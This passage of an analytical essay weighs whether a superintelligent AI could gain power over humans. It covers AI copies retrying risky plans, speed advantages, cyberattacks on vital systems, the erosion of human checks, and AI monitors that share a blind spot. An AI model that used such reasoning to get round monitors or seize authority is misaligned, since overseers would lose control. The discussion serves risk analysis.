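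These replies weaken the comparison with Trevithick, whose invention mostly enriched other people. If thousands of copies of an AI shared a goal, an invention by one would help them all. But copies don't necessarily cooperate. Two copies negotiating for different customers may work against each other, and people could try to keep it that way.

Barak and Edelman give a related reason to doubt that individual intelligence matters much. In computing, a simple machine that passes a certain threshold can carry out any calculation that a more complicated machine can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold when they developed language, and that human achievement has since depended mainly on how well people pool their knowledge. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries. Economic output has grown about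 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, although human brains have not improved.

Branwen replies that people do not have unlimited time and memory. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might in theory come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Branwen also notes that a mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans have driven many species to extinction and travelled to the moon.

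The growth in output since Newton is strong evidence that pooled knowledge matters, but pooling it requires brains that can handle language, so cats can't catch up with us by cooperating more. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence would cross a similar threshold beyond us or only do what we do faster.

Authority can also pass to an AI without a struggle. Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser, which has to explain how each decision would improve something measurable such as market share, from an AI chief executive, whose strategy people have to follow on trust. They think a sensible company board is unlikely to trust an AI blindly. But a board that accepts its AI adviser's suggestions year after year, because they usually work, gives the adviser much of a chief executive's power even if a human keeps the title.

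### Speed, copies and the choice of contest

A superintelligent buyer can gain at most £200 from the piano seller whose limit is £300. If a thousand copies of the buyer haggle with a thousand similar sellers on the same day, they can gain at most £200,000 in total. A player who can enter many contests at once can therefore gain more than the limit on any one of them. People can hire more negotiators too, but training them takes time. A Go champion emerges from millions of children after 15 years or more of practice, as Branwen notes, while a copy of a Go program plays at full strength immediately.

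Copies can also try a risky plan many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would seldom be independent, because a failure might warn the defenders and identical copies share weaknesses. For example, someone who has learned the ring attack on KataGo can beat every copy of the same version.

Speed lets a player use a small advantage more often. A player who wins 51% of bets is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000 of them, which would take 27 years at one bet a day but only ten days at 1,000 a day. Speed helps in financial markets, where trades take a fraction of a second, but it doesn't help much in elections, which happen every few years however fast the candidates think.

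Research might speed up even if each discovery were harder than the last. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman describes a period in which computing power per dollar rose a million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, so each doubling raised the required effort by roughly 16%. Better chips do not create more human researchers, but if AI did the research, Shulman argues, doubling computing performance would also roughly double research labour, or more.

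With twice as much labour and 16% more work to do, each doubling would take about 58% as long as the one before. Research would still have diminishing returns, but progress would accelerate. In practice, chip factories take years to build and experiments take time to run, so the acceleration would probably be slower than this and would eventually stop.

A player whose advantage in one contest is limited can also choose a different contest. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched in nine kinds of contest, but one wins 90% of the time in a tenth. If that rival can choose, it will compete only in the tenth. Branwen notes that machines can also take on problems that people would never attempt, such as using only a photograph to work out where it was taken. A new technology can create a contest that nobody else is ready to enter, at least for a while.

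How much this helps depends on whether the other side can refuse, as people can when an AI offers a trade but not when it launches a cyberattack. If a country has ten vital computer systems, and each has an independent 95% chance of withstanding an attack, an attacker who can try them all has about a 40% chance of getting into at least one. If the defenders raise each system's chance to 99.5%, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%. People can also choose contests. They might take a dispute with an AI to court, or cut off its electricity if they still control the supply.

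### What if people have AI of their own?

Barak and Edelman argue that humans competing with an AI would have powerful AI tools of their own for short-term work, such as programming and scientific research. In one of their thought experiments, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competes with a company run entirely by AI. They expect the fully automated company to have little or no advantage, because greater intelligence helps least with long-range strategy. They also suggest that people could use AI tools to build provably secure computer systems.

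In the betting example, if such help reduced a hostile AI's chance of winning each bet from 60% to 51%, the AI's chance of turning £10 into the whole £110 would fall from 98% to 33%. But if both sides started with £100, an AI that won 51% of the bets would take everything 98% of the time. Tools that are slightly weaker than the AI therefore protect people much better when people still have far more resources than it does.

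Barak and Edelman report that teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since programs improved sharply with AlphaZero, presumably because the humans had nothing left to add. A person who plays the program's moves does no worse than the program, but is no longer making the decisions.

Human supervision also limits the speedup from AI more as machines get faster. Suppose human checks take 1% of a project's time and AI does the rest. If the AI becomes 100 times faster but the checks do not, the project runs about 50 times faster. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster, the project runs only about 91 times faster. A rival that skipped the checks would get the full 1,000-fold speedup, so companies and armies would be under pressure to check less. Barak and Edelman could reply that checking an answer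 is often much easier than finding it, though they say this is truer of an engineer's work than of a chief executive's strategy.

The tools also have to serve the people who use them. Barak and Edelman expect that AI trained on short tasks will usually not develop long-term goals, because its training rewards each task separately. They also think people may be able to extract useful short-term parts from an AI that does have long-term goals. They mention that AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish. That example shows that people can borrow ideas from a system, but not that they can safely remove its goals and keep its abilities.

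If people came to depend on AI to monitor other AI, a flaw in the monitors' training could cause them all to miss the same attack. Ten copies of one monitor might give little more protection than a single copy. Using systems that different companies trained differently would make a shared failure less likely, but only if at least some of them were capable enough to notice what the hostile AI was doing.
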